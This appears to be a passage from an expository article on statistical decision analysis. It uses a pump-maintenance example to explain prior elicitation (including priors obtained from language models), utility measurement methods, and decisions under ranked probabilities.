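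The table shows what each of these inputs would mean for the pump, using the three-state versions of the priors.

| Input | Worn | Failing | Test sum | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frequencies | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | Wait |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.26 | 0.04 | 1.22 | Wait |
| Uniform prior | 0.27 | 0.07 | 1.40 | Wait |
| Upper bound for failing only | 0.25 | 0.22 | 2.10 | Repair |
| Upper bounds for both | 0.53 | 0.22 | 3.21 | Repair |

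The default priors lead to the same decision here, but they would not if the company's test had a threshold of 1.3 instead of 2. Winkler and his co-authors point out that default priors can lead to conflicting decisions when there have been no events. They recommend being "candid" instead of conservative, by putting all the available information into the prior. For the pump, that includes the expert's opinion.

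### Adding the expert's opinion

The expert's probabilities are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. To combine them with the records, the analyst has to decide how many observations her opinion is worth, which is its equivalent sample size. If it is worth n pumps, it counts as 0.45n sound, 0.35n worn and 0.20n failing pumps. Adding the twelve real ones gives these probabilities:

- sound: (9 + 0.45n)/(12 + n)
- worn: (3 + 0.35n)/(12 + n)
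- failing: 0.20n/(12 + n)

The test sum is then (12 + 2.4n)/(12 + n). This is below 2 when 0.4n is below 12, so Wait is the best act until n exceeds 30. The company therefore doesn't need to know whether the expert's opinion is worth five pumps or twenty-five. More generally, if an opinion's test sum S is above 2, Wait is still the best act as long as the opinion is worth fewer than 12/(S − 2) pumps.

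*Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) applies a similar approach to samples with no events. The analyst asks the expert only whether certain "borderline" or "equilibrium" priors are plausible, not for a complete prior.

If the expert has already given a distribution for the failing share, its equivalent sample size is a + b. The curve fitted earlier to her answers had a = 2 and b = 7, so it is equivalent to a sample of nine pumps. With n = 9, the test sum is 1.6 and the company should wait.

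Before showing the expert the twelve records, the analyst can also ask, "If we opened ten similar pumps and none was failing, what would you then say is the probability that a pump is failing?" If she says 0.10, half her original figure, her opinion carries as much weight as observations of ten pumps, because 0.20 × 10/(10 + 10) = 0.10. If she says 0.15, it carries as much weight as 30. The analyst could therefore check whether her opinion is worth at least 30 observations by asking whether ten such results would leave her at 0.15 or higher.

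A third way is to show her pictures of hypothetical samples and let her choose the realistic ones. Pitcan (2026) mentions this method in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* and studies a variant in which the expert gives example values and says how plausible each one is. In the cases he considers, these judgements improve the fitted prior as long as their relative errors are below roughly 60 per cent.

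People are likely to overstate the equivalent sample size, partly because their ranges are usually too narrow and a narrow distribution implies a large sample. The variance of a beta distribution with mean m is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1), so for a given mean, a + b + 1 is inversely proportional to the square of the width. If the expert's distribution should have been 1.5 times as wide, a + b + 1 falls from 10 to 10/2.25, or about 4.4, and her opinion is equivalent to observing between three and four pumps instead of nine.

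Asking how an expert would respond to new evidence can still overstate how much she knows. Ward Edwards's experiments in the 1960s showed that people often revise their estimates less than Bayes' theorem requires, so an expert who barely moves from 0.20 may seem to know more than she does. An engineer may have seen fifty pumps, but if most were at one site, or she saw them only because someone had reported a fault, they are weaker evidence than fifty pumps chosen at random. And if the twelve dismantled pumps helped to form her opinion, adding them to it counts them twice.

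### Keeping a whole set of priors

An analyst who can't justify a single prior can use many at once. In 1996 the statistician Peter Walley proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model, which uses a set of Dirichlet distributions (the extension of the beta distribution to more than two states) as priors. Each prior carries the same weight as s observations, and the set includes every way of dividing that weight among the states. After N observations, the probability of a state seen k times ranges between k/(N + s) and (k + s)/(N + s), depending on the prior.

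With s = 2 and the twelve pumps, the probability of sound is between 9/14 and 11/14, of worn between 3/14 and 5/14, and of failing between 0 and 2/14. The test sum is highest when the prior puts all its weight on failing, which gives (4 × 3 + 5 × 2)/14 = 22/14, or 1.57. This is below 2, so Wait is the choice under every prior in the set. Splitting "failing" into two categories no longer matters, because together they can receive at most the two imaginary pumps.

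The main objection is that nothing determines s. Walley suggested 1 or 2. The gap between the lowest and highest probability starts at 1 and falls to one half after s observations, so with s = 2 the first two pumps halve this gap for every state, which some critics find too quick. Others object that the gap narrows at the same rate for every subject, whether it is pump wear or coin tosses. The probabilities also don't take into account how plausible each state is. The upper probability of "failing" is 2/14, and "hit by a meteorite" would have the same upper probability if the analyst listed it as a state. The lower probability of "failing" stays at zero until the company finds a failing pump, however many pumps it opens.

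The analyst can work backwards and ask how large s would have to be to change the choice. A prior that puts all its weight on failing has a test sum of 5, so the formula above gives a limit of 12/(5 − 2) = 4 pumps. The choice is therefore safe at both of Walley's values of s, but not at 5. The limit is far below the expert's 30 because it allows for the most pessimistic opinion possible.

The same check works when the expert's answers fit several priors equally well. If those priors all lead to the same action, the analyst doesn't need to choose among them. If they don't, the company can ask the expert more questions or open more pumps (a later section covers when that is worth the cost).

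### Records from a different population

Sometimes there are more data, but about something slightly different. Suppose a utility on the coast has opened 40 pumps of the same model and found 18 sound, 12 worn and 10 failing. Salt air may have damaged these pumps. Ignoring them wastes information, but counting them in full gives 15 worn and 10 failing out of 52, which makes the test sum 2.12 and leads to a repair.

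A power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced in 2000, counts each outside observation as a fraction of a local one. If each coastal pump counts as a fraction w, the test sum is (12 + 98w)/(12 + 40w), which is below 2 when w is below two thirds. The company should therefore wait unless it thinks a coastal pump is at least two thirds as informative as one of its own.

In other methods, the discount depends partly on the local data. A commensurate prior treats the difference between the two populations as another unknown to estimate. A robust mixture combines a prior based on the outside data with a vague one, and whichever prior better predicted the local data gains weight under Bayes' theorem. Suppose the company gives equal weight to a uniform prior and a beta prior from the coastal pumps, with a = 10 and b = 30. The probability of finding no failing pump in twelve is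 0.050 under the coastal prior and 0.077 under the uniform prior. The coastal prior's weight falls from 50 to 39 per cent, and the estimated failing share is 0.12, compared with 0.19 if the company had pooled the records. If the company had opened 60 pumps and found none failing, the coastal prior's weight would have dropped below 1 per cent.

Trials of treatments for rare diseases often need outside evidence because they can recruit so few patients. The prior can then determine the conclusion, whereas in a common disease the trial data will dominate a vague prior. Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, reviewed how trials obtain priors from experts. They found 41 publications that described the process in enough detail, 14 of them on rare diseases. In some, experts judged the effect of the treatment,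 and in others they judged how relevant earlier data were to the new trial, and so how much to discount those data.

One team asked an expert only to rank earlier studies by relevance. Ranking is easier than stating a discount, but it may not be enough. The water company could learn from a ranking that the coastal pumps are more relevant than pumps from the 1980s, but not whether their relevance is above or below two thirds. Another team, working on a rare disease, calculated the equivalent sample size of each expert's prior and showed the experts how it would affect the conclusions from hypothetical data, so that they could reconsider.

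Rarity also makes expert judgement harder to use. Each expert has seen few patients, perhaps with different symptoms, so their priors may be vague or far apart. An equally weighted average of such priors is vaguer still, when the trial most needs information. Weighting experts by performance could produce a sharper prior, but it is hard to write test questions about a poorly understood disease. In 8 of the 14 rare-disease publications, the experts instead agreed on a prior through discussion. The rare-disease teams trained their experts more often than the other teams did (12 of 14, against 10 of 27), but otherwise used much the same methods. Morgan and colleagues found no elicitation method designed for rare diseases.

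### Priors from language models

A company with no expert and no outside records could ask a language model for a prior. Most tests of this idea use regression models, which predict one quantity from several others and need a prior for the strength of each relationship.

In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) used a language model to rephrase a task description 100 ways. For each version, they asked the model for a best guess and a standard deviation for every relationship in the regression, then combined the answers into one prior. They tested the method on detecting urinary tract infections from home sensor records of 78 people with dementia. With this prior, the regression reached the same peak accuracy as with an uninformative one, but with only about 15 labelled examples and 220 days earlier in the study.

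That comparison was fairly easy to win, because the uninformative prior had a fixed width. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help* (Zou and Liu, 2026) compared language models with stronger alternatives, including priors centred on zero whose width depends on the data. In a test of predicting New York City home prices from 20 sales, the language model's prior reduced the typical error by 5.8 per cent compared with the best alternative. The advantage fell to 2.2 per cent with 50 sales and disappeared by 100. The best alternative with 50 sales also did better than the language model's prior with 20, so 30 extra sales helped more than the prior did. Zou and Liu then used a fixed rule to select 18 other problems. With 20 observations, the language model's prior clearly helped on six, by 1.7 to 7.4 per cent, and did harm on four, by 8.8 to 57 per cent.

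In an earlier test, a simple statistical model often needed only two real observations, the minimum for estimating a spread, to make better predictions than a language model's prior. For this test, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts*, asked language models for the typical December temperature and rainfall in 25 cities.

A model can also do well because it has memorised the data. Selby and colleagues showed models a single row from each of 11 datasets, without column names. GPT-3.5 identified six and Gemini 1.5 Pro five. A prior from a model trained on the data counts the same evidence twice, as with the expert who had already seen the twelve pumps. The dementia test is useful because its records were private. For the same reason, Zou and Liu chose New York sales from May and June 2026, after the model's training data ended. The model could not have memorised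 those sales, though it may have learned from older ones how prices depend on size and location.

When Zou and Liu hid the variables' names, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same uninformative prior every time, so its useful answers had depended on knowing what the variables were. In three problems based on physics and economics formulas that the prompt didn't state, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got the direction of every real relationship right and gave zero for the irrelevant variables, but it estimated the strengths of the relationships inaccurately.

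Language models also tend to be much too confident. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on population statistics such as rates of illness and average salaries. The models' 95 per cent ranges contained the truth only 9 to 44 per cent of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models were more accurate, but longer reasoning did not consistently help. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler and Hellton, 2025) found that three models' moderately informative priors for heart disease and the strength of concrete were often too narrow to agree with the data. In Selby and colleagues' tests, one small model sometimes gave beta priors with a = 1,000 or more, which are too strong for data from any realistic number of dismantled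 pumps to outweigh.

Correcting the widths of a model's ranges requires calibration questions, whose answers are already known, as it does for human experts. Hobor and colleagues used 30 per cent of their questions to work out how much to widen each model's ranges. The widened ranges then contained the truth close to 95 per cent of the time on most of the remaining questions. Tripling the width of a range also cuts its equivalent sample size to about a ninth.

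Asking the model again doesn't help much. Zou and Liu found that errors in repeated answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, even with different wording or another company's model, and that the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. If the water company gave each answer as much weight as two observed pumps and counted 20 answers as independent, it would give what is effectively one opinion the weight of 40 pumps instead of two.

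A safer method is to take only the central estimate from the language model and use the data to determine how far to trust it. Zou and Liu's version of the robust mixture did this on the 18 problems, and its error was never more than 7.5 per cent above that of the best method they compared. Twelve pumps are too few to show much about how far to trust the model, but the company can still check how far it would have to trust the model for its decision to change. If a model gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for sound, worn and failing, the test sum is 3.1, so the company should wait unless it thinks the model's answer is worth more than 12/1.1, or about eleven, dismantled pumps.

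## Putting numbers on how much outcomes matter

Dismantling more pumps would improve the company's probability estimates, but it wouldn't show how bad a breakdown is compared with a wasted repair. That depends on what the company wants, so the analyst has to ask the manager, who is responsible for the decision.

The easiest way to put numbers on how much outcomes matter is to have the decision-maker rate each one from 0 to 100. But Wakker and Deneffe (1996) point out in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* that nothing guarantees these ratings are the right numbers to average. The ratings may put the outcomes in the right order, but the gaps between them may not match the risks she would take to get from one outcome to another.

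### The standard gamble

The standard gamble ties each number to a choice, as in the last step of Savage's theory. With the best outcome (a sound pump left alone) at 100 and the worst (a breakdown) at 0, a sure outcome has a utility of 60 if the manager finds it exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of the worst. (Reference lotteries for beliefs rely on a similar comparison, but there the unknown is a probability.)

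There are two ways to find the point of indifference. The analyst can fix the sure outcome and vary the chance of winning until the manager can't choose between the sure outcome and the gamble, which gives a matching probability. Or the analyst can fix the gamble and vary the sure outcome, which gives a matching sure amount, also called a certainty equivalent. Suppose a breakdown costs £200,000, and the gamble is an even chance of that cost or no cost. If a sure cost of £120,000 seems as bad to the manager as the gamble, then that cost has a utility of 50. The second method needs outcomes that can vary in small steps, such as money or years of life.

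Anyone who followed expected utility exactly would reveal the same utilities under the probability and certainty equivalence methods. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested this by asking people one kind of question and later a linked question of the other kind. They found serious inconsistencies in all four experiments.

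Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, compared the two methods using small sums of money. When he fixed the gambles and varied the sure amount, 76 people on average valued a 31 per cent chance of $30 the same as a sure $10. When he fixed the $10 and varied the chance, the same people wanted a 54 per cent chance of $30 in place of the $10. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $30 has a utility of 100, the utility of $10 is 31 by the first method and 54 by the second.

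His explanation is that people take the fixed option as their starting point and feel losses from it more strongly than gains. Someone who starts from a sure $10 sees the gamble as a chance to gain $20 or lose $10. If losses weigh twice as much as equal gains, she is indifferent when q, the chance of winning, satisfies 20q = 2 × 10 × (1 − q), so q is 0.5. Someone who starts from the gamble already expects the risk, and should accept a sure $10 in place of a one in three chance of $30, its average value. Both predictions are close to the answers he got. In his main experiment, he gave the two kinds of question to separate groups, 136 students in all, and paid each student for one randomly chosen answer. The odds of a risk-averse answer were over three times as high in the group with fixed sure amounts.

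The same problem affects questions about health, where analysts often use standard gambles. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (2005), Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues asked 65 students to imagine living for 13, 24 or 38 years with moderate pain and some difficulty walking. For each period, the students gave the probability of full health that would make a gamble between full health for the same period and immediate death equally good. In a later session, each student saw the same gambles with their own probabilities filled in, and said how many years with these health problems would be as good as each gamble. Consistent answers would have been 13, 24 and 38 again, but the medians were 17, 27 and 42. For a worse state of health, they were 18, 31 and 44.

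Much of the trouble seems to come from comparing a gamble with a sure thing. Andreoni and Sprenger found that expected utility described choices well when outcomes were far from certain, but failed near certainty for about 40 per cent of people. To avoid this problem, McCord and de Neufville (1986) proposed in *Lottery Equivalents* that gambles be compared with other gambles. For example, if a 50 per cent chance of a replaced pump is as good as a 30 per cent chance of a sound pump left alone, with a breakdown as the alternative in both cases, replacement has a utility of 30/50, or 60 on the usual scale. When Bleichrodt and colleagues asked about 24 years in the first state of health in this way, the median utility was 49, compared with 68 from the question with a sure outcome.

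The probabilities in such gambles should not be too high, because people treat a very likely gain almost as if it were certain. In *How Different Choice Strategies Can Affect the Risk Elicitation Process*, Riabacke, Påhlman and Larsson (2006) asked students to choose between hypothetical gambles. Of these students, 69 per cent would give up at least a tenth of the average payout to raise their chance of winning from 85 to 95 per cent. Some of those interviewed said that 95 per cent felt close to certain.

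### The trade-off method

Comparing gambles requires people to judge probabilities correctly. Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method removes this requirement by using the same uncertain event in every question, so its probability cancels out.

In one of their experiments, people imagined having one of two diseases without knowing which. They had to choose between two operations at once:

| | Years of life with disease 1 | Years of life with disease 2 |
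|---|---|---|
| Common operation | 5 | 6 |
| New operation | 2 | Y |

Each person named the Y that would make the two operations equally good. The average answer was 11.3 years. The experimenters then replaced the 6 in the table with each person's own answer and asked again. This time the average was 17.0 years.

Take someone who gave exactly these answers. Let q be her probability for disease 2, and let u(t) be the utility of living t years. Her first answer means that

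q·u(11.3) + (1 − q)·u(2) = q·u(6) + (1 − q)·u(5),

which rearranges to

q·[u(11.3) − u(6)] = (1 − q)·[u(5) − u(2)].

In the same way, her second answer gives

q·[u(17.0) − u(11.3)] = (1 − q)·[u(5) − u(2)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal. If q isn't zero, it cancels, leaving u(17.0) − u(11.3) = u(11.3) − u(6), so the step from 6 to 11.3 years is worth as much as the step from 11.3 to 17.0.

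The analyst doesn't need to know q. The person can misjudge it or have only a vague idea of it, provided she treats it the same way in both questions. The result also holds if she gives likely or unlikely events too much weight in her choices, because any two fixed weights could replace q and 1 − q in the equations. In some theories, the weights depend on which event brings the better outcome, but here that is always disease 2, so the weights stay the same. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues later extended the method to measure how much more people mind losses than gains (*Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*).

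Two more questions gave averages of 23.1 and 31.5 years. The four steps are 5.3, 5.7, 6.1 and 8.4 years long and are all worth the same, so later years count for less than earlier ones. If 6 years has a utility of 0 and 31.5 years has a utility of 100, then 11.3, 17.0 and 23.1 years have utilities of 25, 50 and 75.

Wakker and Deneffe then asked some of the same people for matching probabilities and ran a similar experiment about investments. If the answers had been consistent, the probabilities would have been 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

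| Utility from the trade-off method | Matching probability, years of life (20 people) | Matching probability, money (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.535 | 0.358 |
| 50 | 0.698 | 0.563 |
| 75 | 0.875 | 0.793 |

Gaps this large could change what the company does. Suppose the manager's true utilities are the 30, 60 and 80 in the pump table, but her matching probabilities are too high by the same amounts as those in the life-years column. The analyst would then record utilities of about 57, 77 and 90. With the expert's probabilities, Repair would still be best. But with the colleague's probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, the choice would change. Using the true utilities, waiting has the higher expected utility, at 80 compared with 75 for a repair. Using the recorded ones, a repair comes out higher, at 87 compared with 84.

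The experiment shows that the two methods disagree, but it doesn't show on its own which one is wrong. The trade-off questions always came first, and Wakker and Deneffe excluded 13 of the 54 people in the life-years experiment, mostly because their answers were incomplete or showed that they had misunderstood. The reason to trust the trade-off figures more is that their derivation needs fewer assumptions about how people handle probabilities.

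The method also takes more work. Each question involves two gambles, which people find harder at first, and measuring a set of utilities takes one more question than the standard gamble does. Errors accumulate because each answer is used in the next question. If the errors are independent and of equal size, the error in the ninth value is about three times (the square root of nine) the error in the first. The analyst also can't choose where the sequence will end. Four people dropped out of the analysis because no length of life was long enough to balance the gambles in their last question. Of 81 people, 16 kept the steps the same length, which may have been a shortcut rather than a preference.

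The analyst can catch some errors by replacing 5 and 2 years with another fixed pair that gives the same first step, then checking that it also gives the same other steps. The pump's outcomes don't come in fine steps, so the analyst could use this method to measure the manager's utility for money, then ask what cost would be as bad as each outcome.

### Several attributes at once

Outcomes often differ in more than one way. A failed pump may cost money, cut off the water and leave it discoloured for days afterwards. Analysts usually score each outcome from 0 to 100 on each of these attributes, multiply each score by the attribute's weight and add up the results.

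Swing weighting is one way to find the weights, as Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg (2012) explain in *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation*. The manager first imagines an outcome that is as bad as possible on everything, such as a cost of £80,000, 48 hours without water and ten days of discoloured water. She then says which attribute she would most like to change from its worst level to its best. If she picks the hours without water, that change gets 100 points. She might find removing the cost 60 per cent as valuable and removing the discolouration 40 per cent as valuable, so they get 60 and 40 points. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. (Ranking the changes is easier than giving points, and the next section covers weights derived from rankings.)

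She can check these weights by working out the price they imply for an hour without water. If the scores change evenly over each range, an hour without water lowers the total by 100/48, or about 2.1 points, and each £1,000 of cost lowers it by 60/80, or 0.75 points. She should then be willing to pay up to about £2,800 to avoid one such hour. If that seems wrong to her, she should change the points.

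Asking her how "important" each attribute is, without giving the ranges, provides no such check. If she says supply matters more than cost, the analyst still doesn't know whether she would pay £1,000 or £100,000 to avoid an hour's interruption. Cooke makes a similar complaint in *Stakeholder Preference Elicitation* (2005). Someone who prefers closing a factory will vote to close it, but he asks what behaviour would show that the person prefers closing it nine times as much.

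The right weight for an outcome also depends on its range across the options. Suppose the company drops its most expensive option, so that costs now differ by at most £40,000. Removing the cost is worth half as much as before, so it should get 30 points. If the manager still gives it 60 because money feels just as important, the price she puts on an hour without water falls to about £1,400, although her preferences haven't changed.

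According to the 2012 review by Riabacke and colleagues, many studies have found that people adjust their weights too little when the ranges change, even when the question includes the ranges. No method had solved this problem by then. One explanation is that people start from a general idea of how important something is and adjust it only partly for the choice in front of them.

Weights also depend on how the analyst divides the attributes. In an experiment published in 1988, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt found that people gave an attribute more total weight when they saw it split into parts. Splitting a category shifts probabilities in the same way. If the manager's 100 points for supply became 70 for daytime hours and 70 for night-time hours, supply's share of the weight would rise from 50 to 58 per cent. The analyst can ask her to compare the combined points for the two parts with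 the points she gave supply as a whole.

Adding up the scores assumes that the value of a change in one attribute doesn't depend on the others. Cooke objects that this assumption often fails. He describes someone who would close a dirty factory when pollution is high and unemployment is low, but keep it open in the reverse case. Scores that fall by the same amount for each extra unit of pollution or unemployment can't represent this preference, but scores that fall by more with each extra unit can. A better example of his point is advance notice to customers, which is valuable only if the company is about to cut off their water. No separate score for notice can represent that, so the analyst should treat notice and interruption as a single attribute.

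### Preferences built during the interview

People may not have a preference to measure until someone asks about it. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argue that people have settled preferences about some matters but construct others while answering, especially when the options are unfamiliar or their wishes conflict. If so, Sprenger's participants may not have had a fixed utility for $10 for his questions to measure.

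In one example from the literature on qualitative decision theory, a man tells his financial planner that he wants to retire at 60. He is restless at work, worried about his health, and increasingly nervous about financial risk. The planner works out several ways to reach his goal, but he dislikes all of them. When she asks why he chose 60, he finds that he has no good reason. His reasons for keeping his salary and benefits are much stronger. She also tells him that many people who retire early are restless and dissatisfied. He puts the question off for at least five years and plans to get more out of his current job.

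If the planner had started with a standard gamble about retiring at 60, she could have obtained a precise utility for a goal that her client gave up within the hour. Expected utility theory starts from a person's preferences and doesn't explain how to revise them sensibly. Critics therefore favor letting people express vague or provisional goals and putting off the numbers, perhaps indefinitely.

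Many decision analysts accept that preferences change during the interview and say this is its purpose. Wakker and Deneffe designed their method mainly for analysts who help a client construct a utility and resolve inconsistencies rather than just record them. Simon French, whom Riabacke and colleagues quote, describes the analyst as guiding people's perceptions towards a consistency they themselves want. Lawrence Phillips adds that the model need only be good enough for the decision at hand, and that the client should be free to revise it as the work proceeds.

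This reply is convincing in the retirement case, because the man could explain why he changed his mind. He had learned something about early retirees and noticed that his target was arbitrary. It is less convincing for the gap between 31 and 54, since nobody would give "you fixed the $10 instead of the gamble" as a reason for valuing $10 more. Consistency doesn't settle which answer to keep, because a client could resolve the conflict by changing either one. An analyst who always starts with the same question may also push every client in the same direction. It is safer to ask in two ways, show the client both answers and find out whether the difference affects the choice.

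### A threshold instead of a utility

Often the manager doesn't need to give an exact utility, only to say whether it is above or below a certain value. Suppose she is unsure about the utility of 30 for repairing a failing pump. If that utility is x, the expected utility of Repair with the expert's probabilities is 80 × 0.45 + 80 × 0.35 + 0.20x, or 64 + 0.2x. Wait has an expected utility of 66, so it beats Repair only if x is below 10. Replace, at 60, is worse than Wait whatever x is.

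The analyst can therefore skip the long search for x and ask her only whether she would rather have the result of repairing a failing pump, or a 10 per cent chance of a sound pump left alone and a 90 per cent chance of a breakdown. If she prefers the repair, x is above 10 and the company should repair. Because a sure outcome may look too attractive, the analyst can also offer a 50 per cent chance of the repaired pump against a 5 per cent chance of the sound one, with a breakdown otherwise in both cases. The threshold is still 10, and if both answers agree, she needn't decide whether x is 20, 30 or 50.

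The other utilities have thresholds too. Each row of this table changes one utility and leaves the rest alone.

| Outcome | Utility in the table | Repair stops being best if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a sound pump | 80 | below 71 |
| Repair a worn pump | 80 | below 69 |
| Repair a failing pump | 30 | below 10 |
| Leave a worn pump alone | 60 | above 71 |
| Replace the pump | 60 | above 70 |

The manager should think hardest about the value of repairing a sound pump, because it is only 9 points from its threshold. Errors can also combine. If she has overvalued repairing both sound and worn pumps, Repair stops being best once both utilities fall below 75.

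The thresholds depend on the probabilities. Wait beats Repair when x is below 20 × (p1 − p2)/p3. With the colleague's probabilities, that threshold is 80, so Repair would make sense only if repairing a failing pump were better than repairing a sound one. The manager can rule that out without a gamble. But if the company averages the two experts' probabilities, the threshold is 33. If her best guess for x is 30, she can't be confident that x is below 33, so she needs to measure it more carefully.

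## What a ranking settles under expected utility

Asking whether x is above or below 33 is easier than asking for x itself, but the question still contains a number. Sometimes an ordering is enough. Suppose the pump expert refuses to give probabilities. She says only that the pump is at least as likely to be sound as worn, and at least as likely to be worn as failing. The company still wants the act with the highest expected utility, so it has to compare the acts under every set of probabilities that fits her ranking. (The sets of priors described earlier pose the same task, but those sets came from data.)

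### Ranking the states

Infinitely many sets of probabilities fit the ranking, but the analyst only has to check three: (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Every other set that fits is a mixture of these three, with weights p1 − p2, 2(p2 − p3) and 3·p3. Because of the ranking, none of the weights is negative, and they add up to p1 + p2 + p3, which is 1. For example, the expert's original probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 are a mixture with weights 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60.

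In the first extreme case, an act's expected utility is its utility in the most likely state. In the second, it is the act's average utility over the two most likely states, and in the third, its average over all three. For any other probabilities that fit the ranking, the expected utility is a weighted average of these three values, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them.

| | Likeliest state | Two likeliest | All three |
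|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 80 | 53.3 |
| Repair | 80 | 80 | 63.3 |
| Replace | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| *Repair minus Replace* | 20 | 20 | 3.3 |
| *Wait minus Repair* | 20 | 0 | −10 |

Repair beats Replace in all three extreme cases, so it beats Replace under every set of probabilities that fits the ranking. The company can drop Replace without knowing how likely the pump is to be failing. Subtracting Repair's expected utility from Wait's gives 20, 0 and −10 in the three cases, so the ranking doesn't settle the choice between those two.

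The analyst might settle the choice by asking the expert whether the pump is more likely to be sound than not. If she says no, p2 + p3 is at least 0.5, so the test sum 4·p2 + 5·p3 is at least 2 and Wait can't beat Repair. (All three of Elliott's sets of probabilities gave Repair because the first state had a probability of exactly 1/2 in each.) If she says yes, the choice is still open. Wait is better with her colleague's probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, but Repair is better with 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24.

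Peter Fishburn studied decisions like this in the 1960s, in *Analysis of Decisions with Incomplete Knowledge of Probabilities*. Kmietowicz and Pearman (1984), in *Decision theory, linear partial information and statistical dominance*, extended his results from rankings to any linear constraints, which are limits on weighted sums of the probabilities. Examples are "failing has at least a one in ten chance" and "worn is at least twice as likely as failing". Each new constraint changes the extreme cases, which a computer can search by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under such limits.

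The same mathematics applies to the weights of attributes. Paelinck's theorem describes all the weights that fit a ranking, and *An elementary proof of Paelinck's theorem on the convex hull* (1991) notes that methods based on it can sometimes identify the best option without estimating any weights. Suppose the manager ranks supply above cost and cost above discoloured water. If one option scores 20 points more than another on supply, 10 fewer on cost and the same on discolouration, its average lead is 20 points on the first attribute, 5 across the first two and 3.3 across all three. Because all three averages are positive, it is the better option under any weights that fit the ranking.

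Comparing two acts requires the difference between their expected utilities, because their ranges can overlap even when one act is always better. Suppose a second contractor offers a repair that is 5 points worse in every state. Its expected utility lies between 58.3 and 75, which overlaps with the first contractor's 63.3 to 80, but the first repair is 5 points better whatever the probabilities are. Drynan (1988), in *Determining Statistical Dominance by Linear Programming*, therefore looks for the smallest possible difference in expected utility between two acts. If it is above zero, the first act always has the higher expected utility.

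Drynan also shows how to eliminate an act that no single rival always beats. Suppose a quick patch has utilities of 88, 65 and 15 in the three states. It does better than Wait if the states are equally likely, and better than Repair if the pump is certainly sound. But the average utilities of Wait and Repair are 90, 70 and 15, which are at least as high as the patch's in every state. So at least one of the two does better than the patch whatever the probabilities are, and the company can drop the patch.

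Numerical bounds remove only some of the difficulty of giving exact numbers. As Nau (1989) points out in *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, someone who puts a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 would presumably be more confident that it is between 0.55 and 0.85, and might venture 0.65 to 0.75 with less confidence. Nothing determines which of these ranges the analyst should use. A ranking doesn't require choosing a range, although the expert may be surer of some comparisons than others.

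### Finishing with maximin

If the expert has nothing more to add, the company needs another way to decide between Wait and Repair. Under the maximin rule, it picks the act whose lowest possible expected utility is highest. The lowest values are 53.3 for Wait, 63.3 for Repair and 60 for Replace, so the company repairs the pump.

Maximin never picks an act that another act beats under every set of probabilities. The ranking also makes maximin less pessimistic. Without the ranking, the lowest expected utilities would be 0, 30 and 60, and the company would choose Replace.

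But the rule is still very cautious. None of the three acts does better when the pump is in worse condition, so each has its lowest expected utility when the three states are equally likely. The company would therefore treat the states as equally likely, however sure the expert was that the pump was sound. If the true probabilities were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, repairing would have an expected utility of 75, against 82 for waiting. Drynan accepts that maximin offers security, but warns that the choice may turn out to be wrong. *Knightian uncertainty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that people who maximise ordinary expected utility can behave the same way if their priors are strange enough, and counts this against the rule.

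### Ranking the outcomes as well

So far the manager's utilities have been exact. Now suppose that she too gives only a ranking. Two contractors offer repairs, one better suited to sound pumps and the other to worn ones. The outcomes for sound, worn and failing pumps are (80, 60, 30) with the first contractor and (60, 80, 30) with the second, but these numbers now only rank the outcomes.

Both contractors are certain to achieve at least 30, and each has probability p1 + p2 of achieving at least 60. The first achieves 80 with probability p1 and the second with probability p2. So if the pump is at least as likely to be sound as worn, the first contractor is at least as likely as the second to reach each level. This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance.

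It decides the matter for every utility function that keeps the outcomes in order. If u is such a function, the expected utility of either repair is

u(30) + [u(60) − u(30)] × P(at least 60) + [u(80) − u(60)] × P(at least 80).

The differences in square brackets are positive, so raising either probability raises expected utility. Here the first contractor is ahead by (p1 − p2) × [u(80) − u(60)], which can't be negative. Conversely, if an act were less likely than its rival to reach some level, a utility function that put nearly all the value on reaching that level would rank it below the rival.

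*Decision making under uncertainty with unknown utility function and rank-ordered probabilities* (Podinovski, 2014) covers the case where the analyst can only rank the states by probability and the outcomes by preference. One way to check whether one act dominates another uses the extreme cases, in which the likeliest states are equally probable and the rest have probability zero. The analyst starts with the likeliest state, then takes the two likeliest, and so on until all the states are included. For each set of states, the analyst sorts each act's outcomes from best to worst and compares the two lists place by place. If one act is at least as good in every place for every set, its expected utility is at least as high under all probabilities and utilities that fit the rankings.

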